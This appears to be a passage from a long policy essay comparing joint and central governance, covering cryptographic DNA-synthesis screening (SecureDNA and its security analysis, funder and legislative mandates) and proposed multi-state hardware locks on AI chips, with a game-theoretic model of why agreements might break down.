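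The scientists adapted quickly partly because they belonged to one profession and the pause delayed their work by only months. Where every member can block a change, joint rules may adapt more slowly than central ones. Amending the United Nations Charter, for example, requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, including any that would lose power. A single authority can change its rules immediately, but it may do so for its own convenience.

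### Mixed designs

The history of recombinant DNA suggests a way to combine the two approaches, in which the people affected help write the rule and a single body applies it. This suits routine work such as reviewing grant applications, which don't each need a vote. The rule must be clear enough for outsiders to see when that body departs from it, and the people who wrote the rule must be able to replace the body.

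Another combination is fast temporary action with joint review afterwards. Suppose any of the twenty laboratories may pause a shipment for three days, after which it goes ahead unless eleven vote to stop it. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless shipment, at least one will pause 64% of harmless shipments. If all objections count towards the same three days, the average delay across all harmless shipments is about two days. If each laboratory had a permanent veto instead, it would block that 64% for good. To prevent endless delay, the laboratories should not let anyone pause the same shipment twice.

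The rule for what happens when reviewers can't agree matters as much as the rule for who acts first. Arbitrum's freeze lasts until voters lift it, so a deadlock would make a temporary action permanent. That is sensible for stolen money, which would be lost if the freeze expired. But when a laboratory is suspended on one rival's accusation, the suspension should end unless a majority confirms it.

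Authorities can also work at different levels. In eastern Spain, irrigators' associations share out the water in each canal, while Valencia's water tribunal settles disputes between communities, as the Cosmos Institute describes. Overlapping authorities need to know whose order prevails. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi froze assets that American authorities were also pursuing. According to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*, the court told the companies holding the assets to follow valid American orders if those conflicted with its own.

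Different conditions favour different arrangements:

| Condition | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the act, and waiting costs little | Joint consent before anyone acts |
| Harm spreads within hours, and a mistaken stop is easy to reverse | Temporary action by one party or a small council, then joint review |
| Cases are numerous and similar, and the members agree on the rule | Joint rule-making with one executor |
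| The members distrust one another and resent outside control | Mutual inspection, with an outside inspectorate beside it |
| Experts disagree about the danger, and mistakes are small | Separate authorities that try different rules |
| One person could cause a catastrophe with materials found everywhere | A central authority that needs joint consent to use what it collects |

Bostrom's argument is persuasive for the last row, but it gives little reason to centralise enforcement for the others. A danger that requires rare equipment or a specialist supplier leaves time to inspect, refuse and appeal. Governments that expect to face the danger in the last row could agree in advance who would have emergency powers, what would trigger them and when they would expire. They would then be less likely to hand unlimited power to whoever was in charge when the danger arrived.

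## Screening DNA orders without trusting one screener

Companies that make DNA to order can inspect a request and refuse it. A customer sends a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company builds the molecule. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. Scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at a cost of more than $10 a letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

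Before a DNA maker can refuse a dangerous order, someone has to compare the order with a list of hazards, and there are good reasons to keep both secret. If makers send every order to a central screener, its staff can read what every drug company is working on, and so can anyone who breaks into its computers. If the screener gives its list to every maker instead, many companies hold a catalogue of dangerous sequences, including new ones that few people know about. A leak of the list would also make screening easier to evade.

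### An honour system

In 2009 several DNA synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening procedure. A member compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. According to Baum and colleagues, members account for an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

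Gammack, who works at a company that screens, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should require every maker to do so. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and a maker that skips it may win the order. The remaining fifth of the market also matters more than its size suggests, because people who want a dangerous sequence are likely to look for a maker that doesn't screen. As with certificate authorities, one careless company can undermine the others' screening.

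The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, tries to make screening easier to adopt. It offers a free, open-source program, the Common Mechanism, which a maker can run on its own computers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, mention years spent building the tool and getting companies around the world to use it. The customer's order stays with the maker, but anyone who runs the program can see its screening criteria. IBBIS also cannot require anyone to use it.

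### SecureDNA step by step

SecureDNA is a free system that tries to keep both the orders and the list secret. An international group of biologists and cryptographers launched it in late 2022. The maker's computer cuts an order into overlapping fragments, the shortest of which are 30 letters long. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 fragments of that length.

Hashing the fragments would not be enough to hide them. Many virus genomes are public, so anyone who held the hashes could hash every fragment of every known genome and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each hash, and it divides the key among several servers by Shamir's method so that no server has all of it. Each fragment goes through five steps:

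1. The maker hashes the fragment and disguises, or "blinds", the result with a random number that it keeps to itself.
2. It sends the blinded value to the key servers. Each applies its own share of the key and sends back the result.
3. The maker combines the replies and removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash of the fragment.
4. It sends the keyed hash to a database, which contains keyed hashes of the hazards.
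5. The database replies with "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

The arithmetic is the same as for threshold signatures, with blinding added. This example uses the eleven squares modulo 23, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. The key is 7, and two servers hold the shares 10 and 2. The fragment's hash is 4, and the maker picks 3 as its blinding exponent.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Remainder after division by 23 |
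|---|---|---|---|
| Blind the hash | Maker | 4³ | 18 |
| Apply the first share | Server 1 | 18¹⁰ | 9 |
| Apply the second share | Server 2 | 18² | 2 |
| Combine the replies | Maker | 9² × 2¹⁰ | 6 |
| Remove the blinding | Maker | 6⁴ | 8 |

The exponents 2 and 10 in the fourth row are the multipliers that recover the key from these two shares. In the last row, raising to the power of 4 undoes the blinding because exponents repeat every 11 steps here, and 3 × 4 = 12 has a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The result, 8, is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 23, so the maker has the keyed hash although nobody used the whole key.

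The servers see only the blinded value, 18. It could have come from any hash except 1, which a real system would exclude:

| If the hash were | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the blinding exponent would be | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Since the maker picked the exponent at random, all ten hashes remain equally likely.

Biologists who add a hazard to the list put it through the same key servers, so the database never receives the sequence itself. If two hazards have the hashes 4 and 6, the database contains 8 and 3. It finds the maker's 8 and reports a match.

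| Party | What it can find out | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The order, and which parts of it match a hazard | The rest of the hazard list |
| The operator of one key server | Whose credentials a request carries, and how many fragments it contains | The order, the keyed hashes and the whole key |
| The operator of the database | The order's length, which entries it matches, and possibly whether it shares fragments with other orders | The sequences of both the orders and the hazards |

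Anyone who has both the whole key and the database's hashes can test likely fragments until they match, and uncover much of the list. Baum and colleagues illustrate a design with five key servers and a threshold of three, so a thief needs three shares of the key. The servers also limit how many fragments a maker can submit, to prevent anyone from discovering the list by guessing.

A thief might steal the shares one at a time, so the servers regularly replace them without assembling the key. A standard way is to add a random line that is zero at x = 0. Adding 4x to the old line, 7 + 3x, leaves the key at 7 but changes the first two shares from 10 and 2 to 3 and 10. A thief who combined the first server's old share with the second server's new one, both 10, would compute 2×10 + 10×10 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11, not the key, 7.

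With three of the five servers offline, no maker could screen orders through SecureDNA. Each would have to either halt its business or ship DNA unscreened, so an outage could lead makers to break the norm.

Some laboratories have good reason to order DNA from a listed virus. A biosafety officer can sign an exemption that lists the sequences a laboratory may have, and the laboratory submits it with a one-time code from a security device. The database then returns a notice to the maker that the exemption covers the match.

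Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real orders from the United States, Europe and China, totaling 67 million letters. Over 99% of the sequences passed. The system denied 0.41% of the genes, and each denied gene came from a close relative of the hazard it matched. This is good evidence that SecureDNA would rarely bother honest customers, but the test provides little evidence of how many dangerous orders it would miss, since very few of the orders were probably dangerous.

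### What an outside analysis found

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined the system around the cryptography. They presented their results at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. The written descriptions left out much of how the system worked, so the researchers reconstructed it from about 64,000 lines of version 1.0.8 source code and the traffic of a copy they ran themselves.

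They then stated precise goals, for instance that a maker and a server should agree on who is talking to whom. A program called CPSA searched for every essentially different way the messages could be exchanged, assuming an attacker who controls the whole network but cannot break the encryption. If a goal holds in every case, the program has proved it for that model, but any case where it fails may be an attack.

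The search found a flaw in the exchange that opens each connection. SecureDNA's designers meant both sides to prove their identity, but only the servers did so reliably. The maker's signed reply did not identify the server it was meant for, so a dishonest server could present it to an honest server and pose as the maker. The dishonest server could then use up the maker's query allowance to learn part of the hazard list.

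A protocol published in 1978 had a similar flaw, which went unnoticed for 17 years until another researcher found it with an analysis tool. Sherman and colleagues proposed that each side's signature should also cover both sides' credentials, and analysis with CPSA showed no case in which the new exchange failed. SecureDNA adopted the new exchange in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code.

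They also found that the system did not securely link the database's answers to the maker's questions. Nobody could exploit this in the version they studied, but a later change to how the system handles connections might have made it dangerous.

Sherman and colleagues considered the risk from both weaknesses low, partly because an attacker would first have to corrupt a server or trick a maker into trusting a false one. By their account, the SecureDNA team had several replies:

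- Keeping the list secret is not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered ones.
- The main defence against misuse is monitoring. Software raises an alert when behaviour looks unusual, staff can step in, and the team can revoke credentials.
- The team avoided the standard format for certificates because it is complex, has limited support in the programming language they use and does not allow several parties to share control of a root key.

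The first reply makes the flaw less serious, but it also weakens the case for such an elaborate design. If only the orders had to stay private, a much simpler system would be enough. The team seems to care most about keeping orders private, because makers might not join otherwise.

Monitoring is harder for outsiders to rely on. The monitoring software is not public, and Sherman and colleagues did not see it. They point out that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, while a repaired protocol keeps working when staff are busy or the budget shrinks.

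### One foundation at the root

The SecureDNA Foundation generates the secret key that the servers share. It also creates the root certificates, handles requests for makers' credentials and exemptions, and releases the software. Sherman and colleagues call it the single root of trust, meaning everything else relies on it and nothing in the system checks it. If the Foundation kept a copy of the key, or someone stole one during key generation, the threshold of three would give no protection.

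Five servers with one owner are one party for most purposes, as the Ronin hack showed. In the trial that Baum and colleagues describe, SecureDNA ran the machines for both the key servers and the database. Whether the network consists of independent authorities, as Sherman and colleagues describe it, depends on who runs the servers and who can change their software.

The Foundation could reduce this dependence by having the servers generate the key together, with no dealer. It could require a minimum number of keyholders, from a group that includes outsiders, to act together to use its root keys, as ICANN does for the root of the internet's domain name system. It could also record each software release and each version of the hashed list in a transparency log, which would show whether makers in one country were receiving a shorter list than the rest.

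### What mathematics cannot enforce

SecureDNA protects an order from the screener, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company can opt out of the system and produce whatever DNA it likes, unless its machine has a built-in lock.

| Requirement | What upholds it |
|---|---|
| The screener cannot read orders | Blinding and keyed hashes |
| No key server can use the key alone | The threshold, if the servers have separate owners and nobody kept a copy of the key |
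| A maker can prove that it screened | A signed, dated receipt from the database |
| The list contains the right hazards | The biologists who compile it |
| Every maker screens its orders | Governments, funders, customers and perhaps insurers |
| The maker obeys the answer | The same parties, or a lock in the machine |

The receipt records how many fragments the maker submitted and which version of the list the database used, so an inspector doesn't have to read the order to check that it was screened. But a receipt for a refused order does not prove that the maker threw the order away.

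The list will need constant updating. Gammack warns that AI tools can help design sequences that may go undetected when compared with known pathogens. SecureDNA's list includes predicted variants of some hazards. Monrad and colleagues think many current screening methods may need further changes because of AI.

### Conditions on research money

Funders can require screening without a new law because they can choose whom to pay. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) told federal agencies to make grant recipients buy only from makers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revision. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

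*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use a screener approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A benchtop machine may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

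Detection is partly joint under this policy. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve, so a warning can reach the authorities even if the supplier is careless. This may be awkward for a screener that cannot read orders. SecureDNA's database could report that a maker's request matched a hazard, but the maker would have to identify the customer.

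Judgment is more centralised because NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for recognising them, and will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. This should work better than letting suppliers vouch for themselves, but a mistake in NIST's list could affect every approved screener at once. NIST's work also depends on its budget, and a later president can change the policy.

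Privately funded laboratories and companies fall outside it. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

### Customers and insurers

Private customers could apply the same pressure. Suppose a maker earns a profit of 20 a year, and screening would cost it 3 a year. If customers who account for more than 15% of its profit refuse to buy unscreened DNA, and it cannot replace them, it earns more by screening. But the most careless makers may have few customers who care about screening.

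Governments are large customers too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal purchasing rules to promote screening. This would cover more buyers than the American policy, which already covers grant recipients.

A boycott also requires customers to know which DNA makers screen, and a list of them may reveal which don't. One goal Monrad and colleagues set for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity", which means making it hard for a criminal to tell which makers might let an order through. Public records like those that helped browser makers would be risky here. A confidential certificate that a DNA maker shows only to verified customers might be a reasonable compromise, though outsiders would find it harder to catch a false one.

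Insurers could refuse to cover makers that have no screening receipts, or charge them more. A receipt might help a maker defend itself in court after a customer misused its DNA, which would save the insurer money. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $10 million, a pandemic costs the insurer no more than a $10 million accident, so its premiums won't reflect the harm that screening is mainly meant to prevent. This makes insurance a poor substitute for a legal duty, though it may be good at encouraging record-keeping.

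### A duty for every maker

A law can reach the makers that funders and customers miss. An American bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require makers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026, joined by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that the bill would cover every provider that sells to customers in the United States and test providers with audits and simulated attacks. The House of Representatives has a separate bill, H.R. 10197. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, when NTI urged it to combine them.

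The European Union also had no general screening duty in force. The most likely route to one is the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in late 2025. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress on part of it in June, but OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) shows that Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal in October. Some worried about new bureaucracy, and Austria's federal states had warned against giving the Commission ever more power. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares a binding regulation with voluntary guidance and with conditions on research funding and public purchasing.

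The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering a law. One option was to amend existing legislation to require laboratories to check that their customers were legitimate.

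DNA makers that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want laws that require screening, because their careless rivals would have to pay for it too. This could tempt them to ask for rules that only large companies can afford. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards would make this less likely, and that free tools have already made compliance much cheaper. They cite a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of a rare catastrophe, but even a small chance could justify such a cheap check.

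A national law also has limited reach abroad. Hopkins expects that foreign makers may adopt screening to keep American customers, which would spread the rule without a treaty. Makers with no American customers would lack that incentive, though their own governments could require screening.

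## Rules on AI chips that several states must sign

A DNA maker can ignore SecureDNA's answer unless the maker's machine has a built-in lock. Some researchers want to put a similar lock on AI chips and let several governments control it together. A government could then promise to limit its AI projects, and its rivals would not have to trust it to keep that promise.

A lock on chips could work because the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

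### What the lock would do

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, in 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. A guarantee processor checks what the chip does against a set of rules. A secure enclosure around the chip and the processor stops people from disconnecting the processor or feeding it false data.

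The processor could count the calculations in a training run and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed ceiling. Other countries could check the signature without learning how the developer built its model. The processor could also halt any run that reached the ceiling, unless the model had passed certain safety tests.

A chip that enforces limits needs a stronger enclosure than one that only reports. If the chip only reports, its enclosure just has to show damage, because a government that cheats in secret can't risk an inspector finding that damage. But visible damage won't deter a government that no longer cares who knows, so an enclosure that protects limits must detect an attack and permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets past the rules.

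### Where the proposal stands

FlexHEG was still a proposal in early December 2026, and no government had adopted it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes counting calculations on the chip as the most technically ambitious way to monitor AI hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters that engineers could adapt for this purpose.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. They estimated that manufacturers would take one to four years to add it to every leading chip design, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

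Engineers could attach separate parts to existing chips sooner, but attackers could remove them more easily. Changing only the firmware, the built-in code that runs a device's basic functions, would be faster still, but it would rely on whatever protection the chips already have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

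The closest American proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require location tracking or a remote off switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The United States alone would control this system and enforce the export rule, whereas flexHEG is meant to allow shared control.

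### How a rule would reach a chip

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a basic procedure for changing the rules:

1. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, each create a signing key. The factory builds the matching public keys into every guarantee processor.
2. When the approvers agree on new rules, each signs the update. The processor accepts it only if it carries all their signatures.
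3. The update has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which a clock in the device tracks.
4. Before that date, the user installs the next update. If the approvers can't agree on one, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
5. If the user installs neither an update nor an extension in time, the chip locks or falls back to a restricted set of uses.

They also consider a k-of-n version, in which some states may have more votes than others.

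Expiry dates prevent users from keeping old rules forever. Suppose an update lasts 13 weeks and the approvers sign stricter rules two weeks after it takes effect. A user who refuses to install the stricter rules can keep using the old ones for at most 11 more weeks. The first versions might last only a month, so that everyone would soon have to install fixes for early faults.

### The state that tolerates most risk

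When every state must sign, any of them can block a rule that would favour the others. But a new restriction also can't begin until the most risk-tolerant state agrees to it. Suppose five states agree on the evidence but differ in how much risk of disaster they will accept before limiting AI training: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If all five must sign, the limit can't begin until the risk exceeds 20%, whereas if three signatures are enough, it can begin once the risk exceeds 5%.

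Adding approvers makes this worse. A sixth state would delay the limit for everyone if its tolerance were 30%, but would change nothing if it were 1%. Talks among more states would also take longer, and AI may develop faster than the states can negotiate.

The effect reverses if the chips start with strict rules and the approvers must all agree to relax them. The most cautious state then decides, as the most reluctant laboratory did when all twenty had to approve publication. A unanimity rule therefore favours the starting rules, which may matter more than anything the approvers sign later.

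### Majorities against one state

If a rule doesn't need every state's signature, no single state can block it, but the others can combine against one. They could sign a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or threaten to do so unless that country shares its technology. There is no known test a chip could run to distinguish an unfair rule like this from a genuine safety measure.

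A major state would probably demand enough votes to block updates by itself. Aarne and Petrie put that number at n − k when an update needs k of n votes, but, as with shared keys, blocking takes n − k + 1. If an update needs seven of ten votes, a state must hold four to block it alone.

If several states demand a veto, the threshold has to rise. Two states can each hold four of the ten votes, but three cannot. Three states can each have a veto only if an update needs at least eight votes, and five can only if it needs at least nine. Thresholds that high have most of the drawbacks of requiring unanimity.

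One argument for letting a large majority overrule even a powerful state is that one country might otherwise use AI to dominate the rest. States might accept the risk of being overruled if none of them knew which would lead in AI, but this seems unlikely while the leaders are easy to identify. Small states, by contrast, may see little reason to join a system that the large ones control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of small states could act as one approver.

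### Expiry as a threat

Without extensions, an approver could refuse to sign the next update and so make every chip lock when the current one expired. It could demand money, technology or an unrelated political concession in return for its signature. The threat might be hard to believe, because carrying it out would also lock the approver's own chips. But a state that had secretly found a way around the lock could shut down everyone else's chips and keep its own running.

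Extensions make this harder because fewer signatures can keep the current rules in force. They also create a new way to cheat. After a worrying discovery, all the approvers might sign stricter rules, and one could then equivocate by secretly signing an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that newer rules exist, and the other states might never see the extension.

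The number of signatures required for an extension determines which danger is greater. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who could secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who could force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two signatures look like a sensible compromise, but two allied approvers could then either cheat the third or threaten it with a shutdown.

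Chips could also prove to other countries which version of the rules they were running, and block a return to an earlier one. A government could get round this by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and moving them to a secret data centre.

Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would give every signature a serial number and refuse to sign two versions that overlap. They leave the details to further research. The main difficulty is that each government would hold the device meant to restrain it, and could spend years and a large budget trying to open it.

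### Fallbacks and rules that only loosen

Expiry would be a weaker threat if chips never locked completely. Under a "baseline ruleset", an expired chip would still run small jobs, and perhaps models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take these uses away. States might be more willing to accept majority voting if they could let their chips fall back to the baseline when they disliked a new rule.

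This baseline would protect a hospital that uses AI to read scans much better than it would protect a company trying to build the next leading model. Major states would probably not accept losing the ability to do advanced research indefinitely. The baseline would also be very hard to build into early versions. As developers learn to do more with fewer calculations, jobs small enough to fall outside the rules today could become dangerous later.

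Another option is a "ratchet", which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to drop expiry dates and let users choose whether to install each update, since they would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody could then extract concessions by threatening to stop the chips from working, and a future government could not use the system to add oppressive rules.

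But nobody could make users install a security fix either, or restrict a danger discovered later. The first rules would therefore have to be very strict, for example forbidding every large job until the approvers agreed that its type was safe. Governments might accept such strict rules after a major accident, but probably not before.

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, it might be reasonable to require every major power's consent to continue it. They think the veto would be more practical if it covered only the chips that companies use for research, so that a dispute would not shut down services people already depend on.

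### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes a simpler system built around such a veto. To keep running, each industrial AI chip would need a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could authorise one chip without authorising them all. If any body refused to sign, every chip would stop.

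Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would support this only if he were convinced that making people legally liable for AI harms was not enough. He expects such a pause to be temporary, because a task that now requires a supercomputer may run on a laptop in five years.

Using the same signatures for every chip makes it difficult to exempt a favoured company or an army. But to stop a single rogue laboratory, the bodies would have to shut down everyone else too, and they might hesitate for too long.

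Weekly signing could also fail by accident. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week because of a fault, a strike or a lost key. The three bodies must produce 156 signatures a year, so the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79%. They could sign several weeks in advance, much as ICANN did during the pandemic, but then they could not begin a pause until those signatures ran out.

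Aarne and Petrie describe an almost opposite scheme, in which each chip needs its own licence but any one of several major states can grant it. These states can therefore disable someone's chips only if they all refuse to license them.

| Arrangement | What keeps a chip running | What stops one user's chips | What stops every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's weekly signatures | All three bodies sign | Nothing, unless every chip stops | One body refuses |
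| A licence from any major state | One state grants it | Every state refuses that user | Every state refuses everyone |
| A licence from the user's own government | That government grants it | That government refuses | Every government refuses |

A licence that any major state can grant protects companies and dissidents well against a hostile government, but it is a weak sanction because a violator needs only one ally. It would work best against criminals or missing chips, which no major state wants to be seen protecting. Buterin's arrangement is better for a danger that threatens everyone, provided that the three bodies are very reliable and none would use its veto for other purposes.

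Buterin also suggests that a chip could require proof that its signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could see them. If flexHEG chips did this, an approver that extended old rules for its own use would have to do so in public.

### When it pays to break the agreement

Even a well-designed lock will fail if governments think they would do better without it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to examine this. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. The model then uses three other quantities:

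- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, and keeping the agreement is worth 1. The side that breaks the agreement first can expect a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the probability of a catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability of winning after breaking the agreement. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as this payoff is less than 1.

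If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1, so breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the first side to do so wins more than 74% of the time. The 10% figure is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that, and they also count great-power wars as catastrophes. The model depends, however, on what the two governments believe, and they may be more confident than the researchers.

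If the risk is high enough, no side gains by breaking the agreement, even one that is certain to beat its rival. If P(W|D) is 1, the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must exceed 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), which appears to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from their own condition.

| Value of winning | With a 10% risk, breaking pays if the first side wins more than | Risk above which breaking never pays | Level printed in the paper |
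|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | 17% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 67% | 33% |

The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2. When it is worth less, the printed formula overstates the risk needed to keep an agreement stable. The error is more serious when winning is worth more than 2, because unstable agreements then look safe. For example, if winning is worth 3 and the risk is 40%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile at any chance of winning above 56%, but the printed formula implies that nobody would ever break it. The error doesn't affect the 74% figure.

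A country that is already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement's 1. Its rival could make up the difference with a concession, such as better terms of trade. The leader would join without a concession if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%.

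### What the model leaves out

The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a nuclear war or human extinction. Most governments would presumably prefer losing to either. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in the example falls to 68%, so breaking the agreement becomes more tempting. The model also assumes that an agreement removes the risk of catastrophe entirely. If a 5% risk remains, the figure is 70%.

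The model also assumes that each side trusts the other to cooperate. Suppose the first side to break the agreement would win 70% of the time, which is below the limit of 74%, and that each side has an even chance if they break it together. Breaking it first is worth 0.945, being betrayed is worth 0.405, and breaking it together is worth 0.675. A government should keep the agreement only if it thinks the chance that the other will break it is below about 17%. The model is therefore better evidence that an agreement could last between governments that trust each other than that suspicious governments would reach one.

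Real governments also have more than two choices. A government might refuse a single inspection or quietly study ways to defeat the lock without starting a race. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge these simplifications but expect the general conclusions to hold despite them.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare chips that only report with chips that also enforce rules. If reports reveal that one side has broken the agreement, the other can immediately do the same, so the first side gains only a small lead. If the chips enforce rules and one side finds a way around them, its rival's chips are still locked, so the cheat's chance of winning could be much higher. They therefore think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable, although it could collapse very suddenly because both sides would already have large numbers of unrestricted chips. This is a considerable point against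 the joint lock, which they helped to design.

### Tampering

Governments have the money and skill to attack a chip in their possession. Engineers cannot prove that a physical enclosure will resist every drill, laser or chemical in the way that cryptographers can prove some properties of a signature scheme. Aarne and Petrie accept that inspectors would still have to look for damage.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a state has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random inspection of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Sampling works well against attacks that require someone to open each device, but not against a common-cause failure such as a software fault that lets an attacker unlock every chip remotely.

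### Chips that nobody has registered

Inspectors can examine only the chips they know about. Epoch AI, a research institute, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and has large cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or supermarket from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If the owner tries to hide it, even a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure comes from one study of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

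A state could use hidden chips to break a strict limit on AI training much more easily than a loose one. Proposed ceilings on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the lowest ceiling in about three days and the highest in about eight years.

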